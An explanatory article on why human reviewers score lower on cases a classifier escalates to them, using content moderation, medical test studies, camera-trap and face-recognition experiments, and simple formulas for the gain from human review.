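# Measuring human reviewer accuracy when machines have removed the easy cases

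## What does an accuracy figure for a human review queue measure?

A human review queue is a set of cases that an automated system passed to people instead of deciding. Social media companies run such queues for posts that may break their rules, and similar arrangements suit fraud detection and medical triage. Managers usually want to know how often the reviewers are right, so someone checks a sample of decisions and calculates the percentage that were correct. This figure is often compared with the machine's. A higher figure for the machine does not show that the reviewers are the weak part of the system, because the machine decided the cases with confident scores and the reviewers got the rest.

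### How a case reaches a reviewer

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, gives each new case a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be positive. A positive case has the property the system exists to find, such as a rule violation, a fraud or a tumour. Other software compares the score with a threshold and either acts on the case or sends it to a person. Meta (2022) describes this division of labour on Facebook and Instagram. For example, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team.

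*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a version with two thresholds. Suppose a platform sets them at 0.1 and 0.9. A post that scores 0.03 stays up automatically, a post that scores 0.97 comes down automatically, and a post that scores 0.55 goes to a reviewer. If the scores are calibrated, 70 in every 100 posts that score 0.7 break the rules. The machine's best guess on a post with score p is then wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, which is highest when p is 0.5. An organisation that can do a fixed number of reviews, and wants the highest overall accuracy, does best to use them on the cases nearest 0.5. A well-designed queue is therefore full of the cases the machine is most likely to get wrong.

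Machine-decided cases are those the machine closes alone, and escalated cases are those it passes to a person. People may see cases for reasons other than low confidence. For example, Amazon Augmented AI, a routing tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, can send reviewers either every prediction below a chosen confidence level or a random percentage of predictions as a check on the model. (AWS closed the tool to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to a notice in AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, but existing customers can still use it.) The two settings give reviewers very different sets of cases, so a reviewer's score on one set is a poor guide to their score on the other.

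An accuracy of 88% means that the reviewers agreed with somebody else's answer 88% of the time. Moderation teams commonly take regular samples of past decisions and review them again to see whether they were right, according to *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). The auditor's answer serves as the reference answer, which counts as correct for scoring but may be wrong. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, point out that subjective judgement and bias are a concern with auditors as well as with the people they audit. In medicine, the reference answer often comes from other doctors. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give the example of chest X-rays, where a single radiologist could be tested against the consensus of three or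 more others.

### Three sets of cases

A hypothetical platform receives 10,000 posts in a day, of which 1,000 break its rules. The machine decides 8,000 posts and escalates 2,000. An auditor checks every decision, so there is no sampling error, and finds the following.

| | Machine-decided cases | Escalated cases (people decide) | All incoming cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed (true positives) | 150 | 700 | 850 |
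| Violating posts left up (false negatives) | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Permitted posts removed (false positives) | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| Permitted posts left up (true negatives) | 7,770 | 1,060 | 8,830 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The machine was right on 7,920 of its 8,000 posts, or 99%. The reviewers were right on 1,760 of their 2,000, or 88%. The whole system was right on 9,680 posts out of 10,000, or 96.8%, which is the average of the other two figures weighted by workload (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 88%). Researchers call the machine's share of the workload, here 80%, its coverage.

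A typical dashboard shows the 99% for the machine and the 88% for the people. This comparison is misleading, even if nobody intends it to be. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* defines the error rate as the percentage of decisions that a quality check finds to be incorrect, and the machine and the reviewers each decide only their own cases. An auditor therefore samples the machine's decisions from its 8,000 cases and the reviewers' decisions from their 2,000. The 96.8% covers all 10,000 posts, but it measures the machine and the reviewers combined. The table doesn't show how accurate either would have been if it had decided all 10,000 alone.

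The machine's accuracy figure can also rise without any improvement in the machine. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a classifier that labels peer reviews of scientific papers as human-written, AI-generated or refined by a language model. By default it labels every review. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the same classifier labels 79% of them, and its accuracy on that set rises to 94.7%. The remaining 21% would go to manual labelling. The classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 0.72 and its right ones 0.91, so a threshold between the two excludes a large share of its mistakes from its accuracy figure. People would then have to label the reviews on which it would have made those mistakes.

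### What the measures count

Accuracy is the simplest of several measures that auditors can calculate from the same four counts. The others separate the kinds of error that accuracy combines.

- Accuracy is correct decisions divided by all decisions, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), where the letters stand for true and false positives and negatives.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positive cases that the decider catches, TP / (TP + FN). The reviewers caught 700 of 800 violating posts, or 87.5%. The machine caught 150 of 200, or 75%.
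- Specificity is the share of negative cases that the decider correctly leaves alone, TN / (TN + FP). It comes to 88.3% for the reviewers and 99.6% for the machine.
- Precision is the share of positive decisions that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Of the posts the reviewers removed, 83.3% broke the rules, and the machine's figure is the same.
- Prevalence is the share of positive cases in a set, whatever anyone decides about them. It is 40% in the queue, 2.5% among the machine-decided posts and 10% overall.

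The machine's accuracy is eleven points higher than the reviewers', its sensitivity is twelve and a half points lower, and its precision is the same. Much of the difference in accuracy comes from prevalence. A program that left every post up would be 97.5% accurate on the machine's posts and 60% accurate on the reviewers'. The machine's 99% is 1.5 points above that baseline, and the reviewers' 88% is 28 points above it. Neither gain is a fair measure of skill, but together they give an idea of how much an accuracy figure can depend on the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, positive and negative cases in a set. Medical statisticians call the resulting shift in measured accuracy the spectrum effect.

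Published accuracy figures have the same problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and rule-breaking content, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, objected that the law does not specify the data or the reference answers to measure against, and that any system can score well on literal accuracy when violations are rare. They argued for precision and recall instead. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first in a common format, which includes all three measures. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight large platforms. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy, 86%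 precision and 0.15% recall for its moderation of user content. If these figures describe the same set of items, the system caught about three of every 2,000 violations, and roughly 1.1% of the items were violations. A system that removed nothing would then also have been 98.9% accurate.

Even recall depends on which cases are included in the denominator. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that automation dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that its automated enforcement decisions had a precision of 97.6%. The precision figure leaves out everything TikTok's moderators decided and every post the machine allowed. In the table that Trujillo and colleagues compiled, TikTok's recall is also 93.8%. That may be a coincidence, but it is more probably the same number under another name. If so, the denominator is the violating content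 that TikTok found, which excludes what both the machine and the moderators missed. Estimating how much they missed requires a random sample of all content, which TSPA describes as expensive because skilled people must review many posts that turn out to be harmless.

There are no matching figures for human reviewers. Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the accuracy requirement covers only automated systems. In 2019, experts asked Facebook, in a report it had commissioned, to publish precision and recall for both human and automated judgements. According to Davy, Facebook has not done so. Outsiders who want to compare people with machines therefore often have figures only for the machines.

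### Hard for whom?

Difficulty here means the probability that a given decider gets a case wrong, so an escalated case that is hard for a machine can be easy for a person. Meta gives the example of a misleading post about public health, followed by a near-identical image in which two small wording changes make the headline true. People can see the difference fairly easily, while software that looks for close matches to known violations may well remove both. But the same software can recognise one image millions of times, which no review team could do.

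Part of the gap comes from differences in information. Mozannar and colleagues' model allows for a person who sees things the classifier does not, and such a person may find an escalated case straightforward. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) makes the general claim that reviewers tend to decide better than technology when there is a lot of ambiguity or nuance in how a policy applies. This is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own practice, not a measurement. Some cases are hard for both people and machines, such as a clip too blurred to make out.

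A confidence threshold selects cases that are difficult for the machine. How difficult those cases are for people has to be measured separately. Muric and Minton assume in their model that reviewers are perfect, which amounts to treating every escalated case as trivial for a person. This assumption is harmless when calculating where to set thresholds, but it would make the accuracy of any review queue 100% by definition. Some researchers also account for the reviewer when routing cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) evaluates systems in which the score that triggers escalation usually estimates whether the person is more likely than the machine to be right. Such a queue should contain fewer cases that both would get wrong, so its reviewers could score higher than equally skilled reviewers whose cases are selected by a confidence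 threshold alone.

### What people want the figure to answer

Managers use the 88% figure to try to answer at least three questions: how good a particular reviewer is, whether people or machines are better at the job overall, and whether these cases should go to people at all. Each question needs a different comparison, and the figure alone provides none of them.

Judging a reviewer's accuracy requires a comparison with other reviewers who handled the same cases or cases of similar difficulty. A reviewer who handles harassment in a language the classifier processes poorly will receive a different queue from a colleague who handles spam. Comparing a reviewer's current and past scores has a similar weakness. If engineers raise the machine's coverage from 80% to 90%, the easier half of the queue may disappear, and the reviewer's score can drop even though they are working exactly as before.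 One remedy is to mix cases with known answers into the normal workflow, which TSPA calls reverse quality sampling. Every reviewer then faces the same test, but old cases may not resemble new ones, and reviewers may notice that they are being tested. Successful appeals are cheaper but weaker evidence, because users who appeal are not typical of all users whose posts are removed.

Finding out whether people or machines are better overall requires both to decide the same random sample of all 10,000 posts, including those the machine would normally close alone. A sample from the queue would not answer this, however large it is, because the queue over-represents the kinds of posts the machine handles poorly.

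Whether escalation improves accuracy depends on how the reviewers and the machine compare on the escalated posts alone. Palomba and colleagues imagine a platform that has begun sending a small part of its hate-speech moderation to people, and whose stakeholders ask how the change has affected accuracy. To answer them, the platform needs the machine's shadow decision on each escalated post, meaning the decision the machine would have made, which the platform records without acting on it. Suppose the machine would have been right on 75% of the 2,000 escalated posts. The reviewers, at 88%, then made 260 more correct decisions than the machine would have. If the machine's figure had been 91%, escalation would have resulted in 60 fewer correct decisions and used the reviewers' time. The gain from escalation is the reviewers' accuracy minus the machine's on these posts. It can be positive even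 if the machine would be more accurate than the reviewers over all 10,000 posts. The table cannot show whether the machine would be, because it records only one decision for each post.

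## Why do reviewers score lower when the easy cases are removed, and by how much?

Reviewers usually score lower on a review queue than they would on a random sample of all incoming cases, because many of the cases that confuse a machine also confuse people. The size of the drop depends on how much the cases that are hard for machines overlap with those that are hard for people, which varies a great deal between tasks. Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s, because doctors often evaluate a test on one group of patients and then use it on another.

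### The spectrum effect in medicine

In 1978 the medical researchers Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a clinical study can misrepresent how well a test works in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who is very likely not to be. The test would look better there than in the wider community, where some women are at a very early stage of pregnancy.

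Like the antenatal clinic, studies that compare severely ill patients with healthy people leave out the borderline cases. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias*, an entry in an online guide to errors in health research, cites a review in which such studies inflated a test's diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 4.9. This ratio is (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), and it rises as a test gets better at separating sick people from healthy ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, though, so the size of the inflation is very uncertain and there may have been none. A review queue has the opposite problem, because a confidence threshold removes most of the cases that aren't borderline.

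People still often call this "spectrum bias", a term others drew from Ransohoff and Feinstein's paper. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. Their term seems right for review queues too, because a low score can be a valid measurement of accuracy on that queue.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms but define them differently. They call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients a spectrum effect. It becomes a spectrum bias if the likelihood ratios also differ. Doctors use the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), to work out how probable a disease is after a positive result. If the ratio differs between groups, a doctor who uses the wrong group's figure gets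 the wrong probability.

The data come from a setting much like a human review queue. Pathologists in France read cervical smears from 1,781 women, of whom 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 were at referral clinics because an earlier smear was abnormal. Every woman also had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, and a biopsy if it showed abnormalities, which provided the reference answer. The last row of the table follows from the rows above it.

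| | Routine screening | Referral clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy | about 93% | about 80% |

Accuracy was about 12 points lower on the referred women, but sensitivity was much higher, so the pathologists had not simply got worse. They called many more slides positive in the referral clinics, both rightly and wrongly, perhaps partly because they knew the context and the woman's history. When two pathologists read each slide without this information and settled any disagreements, specificity was 92% in screening and 77% in the referral clinics, and the implied accuracy was about 91% and 84%. The accuracy gap shrank to about seven points, although these readings also benefited from a second opinion. Reviewers who know that a machine has passed them a case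 may likewise shift their threshold, or they may tire after a run of hard cases. But the change in case mix would lower their scores even if they treated every case as before.

### Prevalence and difficulty

The smear readers' cases differed in two ways. The referred women were more likely to have the disease, and the healthy women among them were harder to recognise as healthy. Both differences also arise when a machine builds a queue, and it helps to consider them separately.

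Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of one medical test. About a third showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every one-point rise in prevalence. Prevalence alone should change neither measure, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease and specificity only on people who don't. The link probably arises because places with more disease also see different kinds of patients. A hospital clinic receives patients another doctor was already worried about, and those who don't have the disease often have something that looks like it.

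A simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues shows how much the difficulty of cases affects a test's accuracy when prevalence stays the same. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if it is 7 or more. The test measures the value with some error, so it often misclassifies people at 7.1 and hardly ever people at 12. In one version, the values form a single bell curve, which puts many people near the cut-off. When 20% of them have the disease, the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another version, sick and healthy people form separate clusters with few people in between. At the same prevalence, the figures are 98% and 99%. The same test is therefore wrong about 7% of the time in the first population and about 1.2% of the time in the second.

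For a review queue, the link between these quantities is

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

On the hypothetical platform, the machine escalates 2,000 of the 10,000 posts, and reviewers judge 88% of that queue correctly. Suppose that, as a test, they also judge the 8,000 posts that the machine normally closes. They catch 190 of the 200 violations among them and correctly leave up 7,670 of the 7,800 permitted posts. Over all 10,000 posts, their sensitivity is 89%, their specificity 97% and their accuracy 96.2%. Their accuracy is therefore 8.2 points lower on the queue than on all posts, although their skill is the same.

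Part of the drop comes from the higher prevalence of violations, which is 10% among all posts and 40% in the queue. If reviewers had kept their sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 97%, this change alone would have lowered their accuracy by 2.4 points, to 93.8%. The other 5.8 points arise because violations in the queue are harder to spot than violations in general, and permitted posts in the queue are harder to clear.

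This split depends on which factor is changed first. Changing difficulty first, by applying the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity on the queue to a set with 10% prevalence, would give an accuracy of 88.25%. Difficulty would then account for almost 8 points of the drop and prevalence for a quarter of a point. Neither order is the correct one, so analysts who attribute a fixed share of the drop to prevalence should say which order they used. Prevalence can also have a much larger effect than it does here. The platform's machine had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99.6% on its own cases, and at 40% prevalence the same figures would give an accuracy of about 90% instead of 99%.

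### A formula for the drop

Let h be the probability that a reviewer gets a particular case right, which is one minus the difficulty of the case for that reviewer. Let G be 1 if the machine escalates the case and 0 if the machine decides it. The reviewer's accuracy on a random sample is E[h], the average of h over all incoming cases. The reviewer's accuracy on the queue is E[h | G=1], the average over escalated cases only. The total drop, from prevalence and difficulty together, is E[h] − E[h | G=1].

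The covariance of h and G measures whether they tend to be high together. By definition,

Cov(h, G) = E[hG] − E[h] × P(G=1).

The product hG is zero for every case the machine decides and equals h for every case it escalates. Its average over all cases is therefore the reviewer's accuracy on the queue multiplied by the share of cases in the queue:

E[hG] = E[h | G=1] × P(G=1).

Substituting this into the definition and dividing by P(G=1) gives

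E[h | G=1] = E[h] + Cov(h, G) / P(G=1).

In the example, E[h] is 0.962, P(G=1) is 0.2 and E[hG] is 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.176. The covariance is therefore 0.176 − (0.962 × 0.2) = −0.0164. Dividing this by P(G=1) gives −0.082, which is the drop of 8.2 percentage points.

The covariance is negative if reviewers do worse on the cases that the machine escalates. It is zero if human and machine difficulty are unrelated, in which case reviewers are as accurate on the queue as on a random sample, however difficult the queue is for the machine. It is positive if the machine escalates cases that people find easier than average. The reviewers in the example make 380 mistakes over the 10,000 posts, and their score on the queue depends entirely on how many of those mistakes are in the queue.

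| Share of the reviewers' mistakes that fall in the queue | Mistakes in the queue | Accuracy on the queue | Change from 96.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | +3.8 points |
| 20% (no relation to the machine's difficulty) | 76 | 96.2% | 0 |
| 63% (the example) | 240 | 88% | −8.2 points |
| All | 380 | 81% | −15.2 points |

Equally skilled reviewers could thus score anywhere from 81% to 100%. The score cannot fall below 81% because 380 mistakes can make up at most 19% of a queue of 2,000 posts. In a smaller queue, it could fall much further. If the machine escalated only 400 posts and 240 of the mistakes were among them, the reviewers would be right 40% of the time, even though their accuracy over all 10,000 posts was still 96.2%.

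This result is awkward for organisations that automate more of their work each year. As the queue shrinks, a moderate overlap between the cases that are hard for people and those that are hard for machines is enough to produce a very large drop in reviewers' scores. The formula doesn't give the size of the overlap. Measuring it requires people's answers on both the escalated cases and the rest.

### An experiment with escalated photographs

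*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few experiments in which people reviewed the cases a machine had escalated. It used images from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label wildlife pictures from motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten pictures contain no animal, because wind and heat often set off the cameras. Participants had to decide whether there was an animal in the picture, which can be difficult if it is camouflaged, far away or only partly in view.

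A group of image models gave each picture a score between 0 and 1. Bondi and colleagues then chose the range of scores in which handing pictures over to a person would most improve the combined accuracy, with a penalty for each handover. The range covers about 1% of pictures. In a test set of about 150,000, it contained 1,297 pictures, of which 603 showed animals and 694 were empty. The models were right on 97.8% of the pictures outside the range and 57.7% of those inside it, which is little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

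Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 80 of the escalated pictures. The participants first saw an introduction to camera-trap pictures and worked through ten practice examples. They judged 20 pictures with no information about the models, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Nobody told them that all 80 pictures came from the escalated set.

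The participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% with only the note about deferral, perhaps because they expected a difficult picture and looked harder. Seeing the prediction lowered their average accuracy to 57.8%, from 60.2% without it. When they saw a wrong prediction without the note, they were right on only 41.9% of pictures, which is worse than guessing.

Pictures that were hard for the models also tended to be hard for people. In the two conditions that hid the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the models had classified correctly and 50.5% of those that the models had got wrong. If human and machine difficulty were unrelated, these figures should have been about the same. The participants' ratings also correlated weakly with the models' scores (r = 0.27). These results cover only the escalated set, where every picture was already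 hard for the models, so they do not show how large the overlap is across the whole collection.

The only other human accuracy figure for the whole collection is 96.1%, for individual project volunteers on a mix of pictures from which Bondi and colleagues had removed many of the empty ones. The 38-point difference between this figure and 58.4% can't be attributed simply to removing the easy cases, because the comparison has several problems.

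The biggest problem with comparing the volunteers' accuracy with the participants' is that the two groups were different people. The volunteers had chosen to label wildlife pictures and some may have had a lot of practice, while the participants were new to the task and had seen ten examples. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures also took the survey, but two people are too few to separate the effect of skill from that of the pictures. The 80 pictures were also a little harder than the full set of 1,297, because Bondi and colleagues chose them so that the models were right on exactly half instead of 57.7%. Estimating human accuracy on the full set would require reweighting the results. The reference answer was the volunteers' own consensus, which favours them and is more likely to be wrong on ambiguous pictures.

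The volunteers may also have done better than the participants on the escalated pictures. Bondi and colleagues picked the range of scores using the volunteers' past labels, and handing over to a person improves the expected result only if the person does better than the models in that range. It is unclear how much better the volunteers did, so their own drop could be much smaller than 38 points.

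The formula shows that accuracy could drop by 38 points even if people and models did not find all the same pictures hard. The escalated pictures made up about 0.9% of the test set. If the volunteers were wrong on 3.9% of all pictures and on 41.6% of the escalated ones, about 9% of their mistakes would be on escalated pictures. That is ten times what chance would predict, but the other 91% would still be on pictures that the models decided. This estimate is rough because the 96.1% accuracy figure comes from a different mix of pictures, but it makes such a steep drop plausible when very few pictures are escalated.

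The models in this experiment are at least five years old. A better model would escalate different pictures, probably fewer of them, and people's accuracy on those could be higher or lower than 58.4%.

### Faces that a machine has selected

The Serengeti participants were amateurs, and professionals might do better on hard cases that a machine has picked out. Passport offices have dealt with such cases for years. Face recognition software compares an applicant's photograph with a database of passport photographs and returns the most similar faces, and an officer then checks whether any of them is the applicant under another name. This removes nearly all the easy comparisons, because the software discards over a million faces that look less like the applicant, although it does not escalate only uncertain cases.

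*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people perform this check on real Australian passport photographs. Each participant saw an applicant and a list of eight faces chosen by the software, and had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched. Half the lists contained a match. In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45.1% of lists for adult applicants, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. In the second, 24 passport officers who regularly checked such lists were right 48.1% of the time, no better than 48 untrained people at 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, were right 69.1% of the time.

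White and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment in which people looked for a face among ten photographs and were wrong about 30% of the time. That experiment used photographs taken on the same day, whereas the adult passport photographs were nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing makes a match harder to find, but it cannot explain why people so often chose somebody when no match was present. White and colleagues conclude that faces selected by software from a huge database are easier to mistake for the applicant than faces selected by researchers from a small one.

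An unplanned finding by White and colleagues fits this explanation. Participants were more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), although earlier studies had found that people make more mistakes with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to search and could probably find closer lookalikes. This is the researchers' guess, and they did not test it. If it is right, a larger database would lower reviewers' scores even if the reviewers did not change.

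It is hard to say how much of the poor performance comes from the software's selection, because nobody gave the same participants lists of randomly chosen faces. The share of lists containing a match also differed from real life. White and colleagues cite one estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, nearly all real lists contain no match, and an officer's overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how often they correctly reject a list. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026), which examines Italy's automatic image recognition system, still cites the 2015 error rates of over 50% for adults and over 60% for children. Those rates are better evidence about checking lists of close lookalikes than about comparing faces in general.

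*Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2012) sorted pairs of face photographs by how hard they were for a machine. The study combined three of the best algorithms of the time and used the resulting similarity scores to divide the pairs into groups on which the machine's accuracy was good, moderate or poor. The same individuals appeared in all three groups, so the differences in difficulty came from things like lighting, hairstyle and expression. People then judged whether each pair showed the same person. The machine was more accurate than people in the good and moderate groups, and about as accurate as people in the poor group.

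The machine therefore lost its lead on the pairs that were hardest for it. Its accuracy must have fallen further than people's, as one would expect if people and machines find only some of the same cases hard. Sorting cases by a machine's performance guarantees that the machine will do badly in the bottom group, but people do worse there only to the extent that they have trouble with the same cases. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because advances in neural networks between 2012 and 2014 transformed face recognition, as O'Toole noted in remarks reported by AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics.

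How much the two kinds of difficulty overlap can also depend on what the reviewer sees. In *Unaware Person Recognition from the Body when Face Identification Fails* (Phillips, Rice and colleagues, 2013), several of the same researchers used face recognition algorithms to find photographs in which the face held no useful information about identity. People who saw only the face did little better than chance, but those who saw the whole person were accurate, and accuracy was just as high when the researchers hid the face. Participants said they had relied on the face, but their eye movements showed they had looked at the body.

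The photographs and the machine's difficulty with them stayed the same, but people's accuracy ranged from near chance to good depending on how much of each picture they saw. A company that sends reviewers only the part of each image its software analyses could itself cause much of the drop in their accuracy.

### Strokes that are hard to see

Newer evidence from medical scans also shows why it matters who defines a hard case. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,986 patients with suspected strokes at a South Korean hospital, of whom 3,623 had had one. An ischaemic stroke occurs when a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain, and diffusion-weighted imaging is a type of MRI scan that shows the damage early. Five doctors, four of them still in training, read 250 scans with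 and without a commercial AI program. An employee of the company that makes the program co-wrote the study.

The study classed a stroke as "challenging" if the damaged area was smaller than 0.5 ml in the rear part of the brain's circulation, or smaller than 1 ml in the front part within three hours of the first symptoms. This definition did not depend on the program's confidence, so the study shows how people do on small and early strokes, but not how they would do on a queue of scans for which the program had low confidence.

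Without AI, the doctors found 66.8% of the 130 challenging strokes and all 40 of the larger strokes used for comparison. The same people read both kinds of scan under the same conditions, unlike in the camera-trap comparison. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who had strokes, so prevalence cannot explain the 33-point difference, which comes from difficulty alone.

The doctors' sensitivity over all 170 strokes was 74.6%, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice of 130 hard cases and 40 easy ones. In the full group of patients, only 25.7% of strokes were hard. If the doctors had found 66.8% of those and all of the others, their sensitivity would have been about 91%. This estimate is generous, because some of the other strokes were probably harder to see than the 40 easy ones. Even so, the same five doctors could have scored 17 points higher on a more ordinary mix of strokes.

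The 130 challenging strokes may also have been harder than challenging strokes in general. The hospital's radiologists had originally missed 54 strokes, including 38 of the 932 challenging ones, or about 4%. A random selection of 130 challenging strokes should therefore contain about five that the radiologists missed, and their sensitivity on the strokes in the reader study should have been about 97%. Jeong and colleagues report 80.1%, which implies about 34 missed strokes. They describe the selection as random, but unless the figures contain an error, it included far more of the missed strokes than would be expected by chance.

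The choice of cases also limits what the study shows about the AI program. Jeong and colleagues sampled the cases so that the program's performance would match its performance on the full group. They point out that the radiologists' accuracy was lower on the difficult cases while the program's stayed stable, with a sensitivity of 96.0% for all patients and 94.1% in the reader study. Because the sampling was designed to produce that stability, it is little evidence of how well the program handles difficult scans.

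The full group of patients gives a better idea of how often the same cases are hard for both humans and machines. The program missed 11 of the 54 strokes that the radiologists had missed, or 20%. Overall, it missed about 145 strokes, or 4% of the total. The radiologists and the program therefore missed the same strokes about five times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

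These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much a queue would lower the radiologists' score. The program missed roughly 145 strokes, and the radiologists missed 11 of those, or about 8%, compared with 1.5% of all strokes. If a machine could escalate exactly the strokes it was going to miss, the radiologists' sensitivity on them would be about six points lower than usual. A real queue would also contain strokes that the program had found with low confidence, and the radiologists would probably do better on those, so the drop might be smaller. Six points is far less than the 33-point difference between small and large strokes among the five doctors. The radiologists may have found most of the strokes the program missed partly because they could consult patients' medical records, while the program had only the scan.

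## How can reviewers look worse than the machine and still improve the result?

In the South Korean stroke study, radiologists did slightly worse than usual on the strokes that the AI program missed, but they still found about 92% of them. People can therefore be the right choice to review hard cases even if they score lower on them than on ordinary ones.

### One dashboard, two possible outcomes

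Suppose a machine receives 10,000 cases. It decides 9,000 and gets 98% right. It escalates the other 1,000 to reviewers, who get 75% right. That makes 8,820 + 750 = 9,570 correct decisions, so the system is 95.7% accurate. Whether the reviewers helped depends on the machine's shadow accuracy, which is how often it would have been right on the 1,000 escalated cases.

| | Shadow accuracy of 60% | Shadow accuracy of 80% |
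|---|---|---|
| Dashboard figures (machine, people) | 98%, 75% | 98%, 75% |
| System accuracy without people | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| System accuracy with people | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Effect of human review | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |

In the first case, the reviewers prevent 150 errors, about a quarter of the 580 that the machine would have made alone. In the second, they add 50 errors. A manager who saw only the dashboard could not tell whether to hire more reviewers or close the queue.

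The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let e be the share of cases that the machine escalates, a its accuracy on the cases it decides, m its shadow accuracy on the escalated cases, and h the reviewers' accuracy on them. With people, the system's accuracy is (1 − e)a + eh. Without them, it is (1 − e)a + em. Subtracting the second from the first gives

change in system accuracy = e × (h − m),

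or the share escalated multiplied by the gain from escalation. In the example, this is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points or 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 points. The machine's accuracy on its own cases cancels out, so the 98% has no bearing on whether human review helps.

Palomba and colleagues prove the same identity and measure the gain on several datasets, using routing methods designed to send people the cases on which they have the advantage. When the model kept about 90% of cases, the gain was 26.5 points on everyday photographs and 29.5 points on hate-speech posts. By the identity, people added roughly 2.7 and 3 points to the two systems' accuracy by deciding the remaining cases, more than the 1.9 points they added on each dataset when they decided every case.

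People did less well on pictures of galaxies. When the model kept less than 70% of these, the gain was negative. When it kept 80% and 90%, the gains were 6.8 and 9.6 points, but Palomba and colleagues treat both as statistically indistinguishable from zero because they had set a very strict threshold to allow for more than 600 tests. Tested on its own, either result would have narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. It is therefore unclear whether people helped with the hardest galaxies.

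The gain is also an average, which can hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, when the model kept 80% of cases, the gain was 20.9 points overall and 26.2 points for male patients. For female patients, it was smaller and not statistically different from zero.

### Simpson's paradox

An option can look worse overall even though it is better in every subgroup, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A well-known example comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which counted a kidney-stone treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, in 83%. *Confounding*, an online explanation of the study, separates the patients by stone size.

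| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) |
| Keyhole surgery | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but looked worse overall because doctors tried to reserve it for patients with very large stones. About 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. If both treatments had the same mix of stones as all 700 patients, their success rates would be about 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures. Chance could explain the differences within each group, especially for large stones, so the data illustrate the paradox but are weaker evidence of which operation works better.

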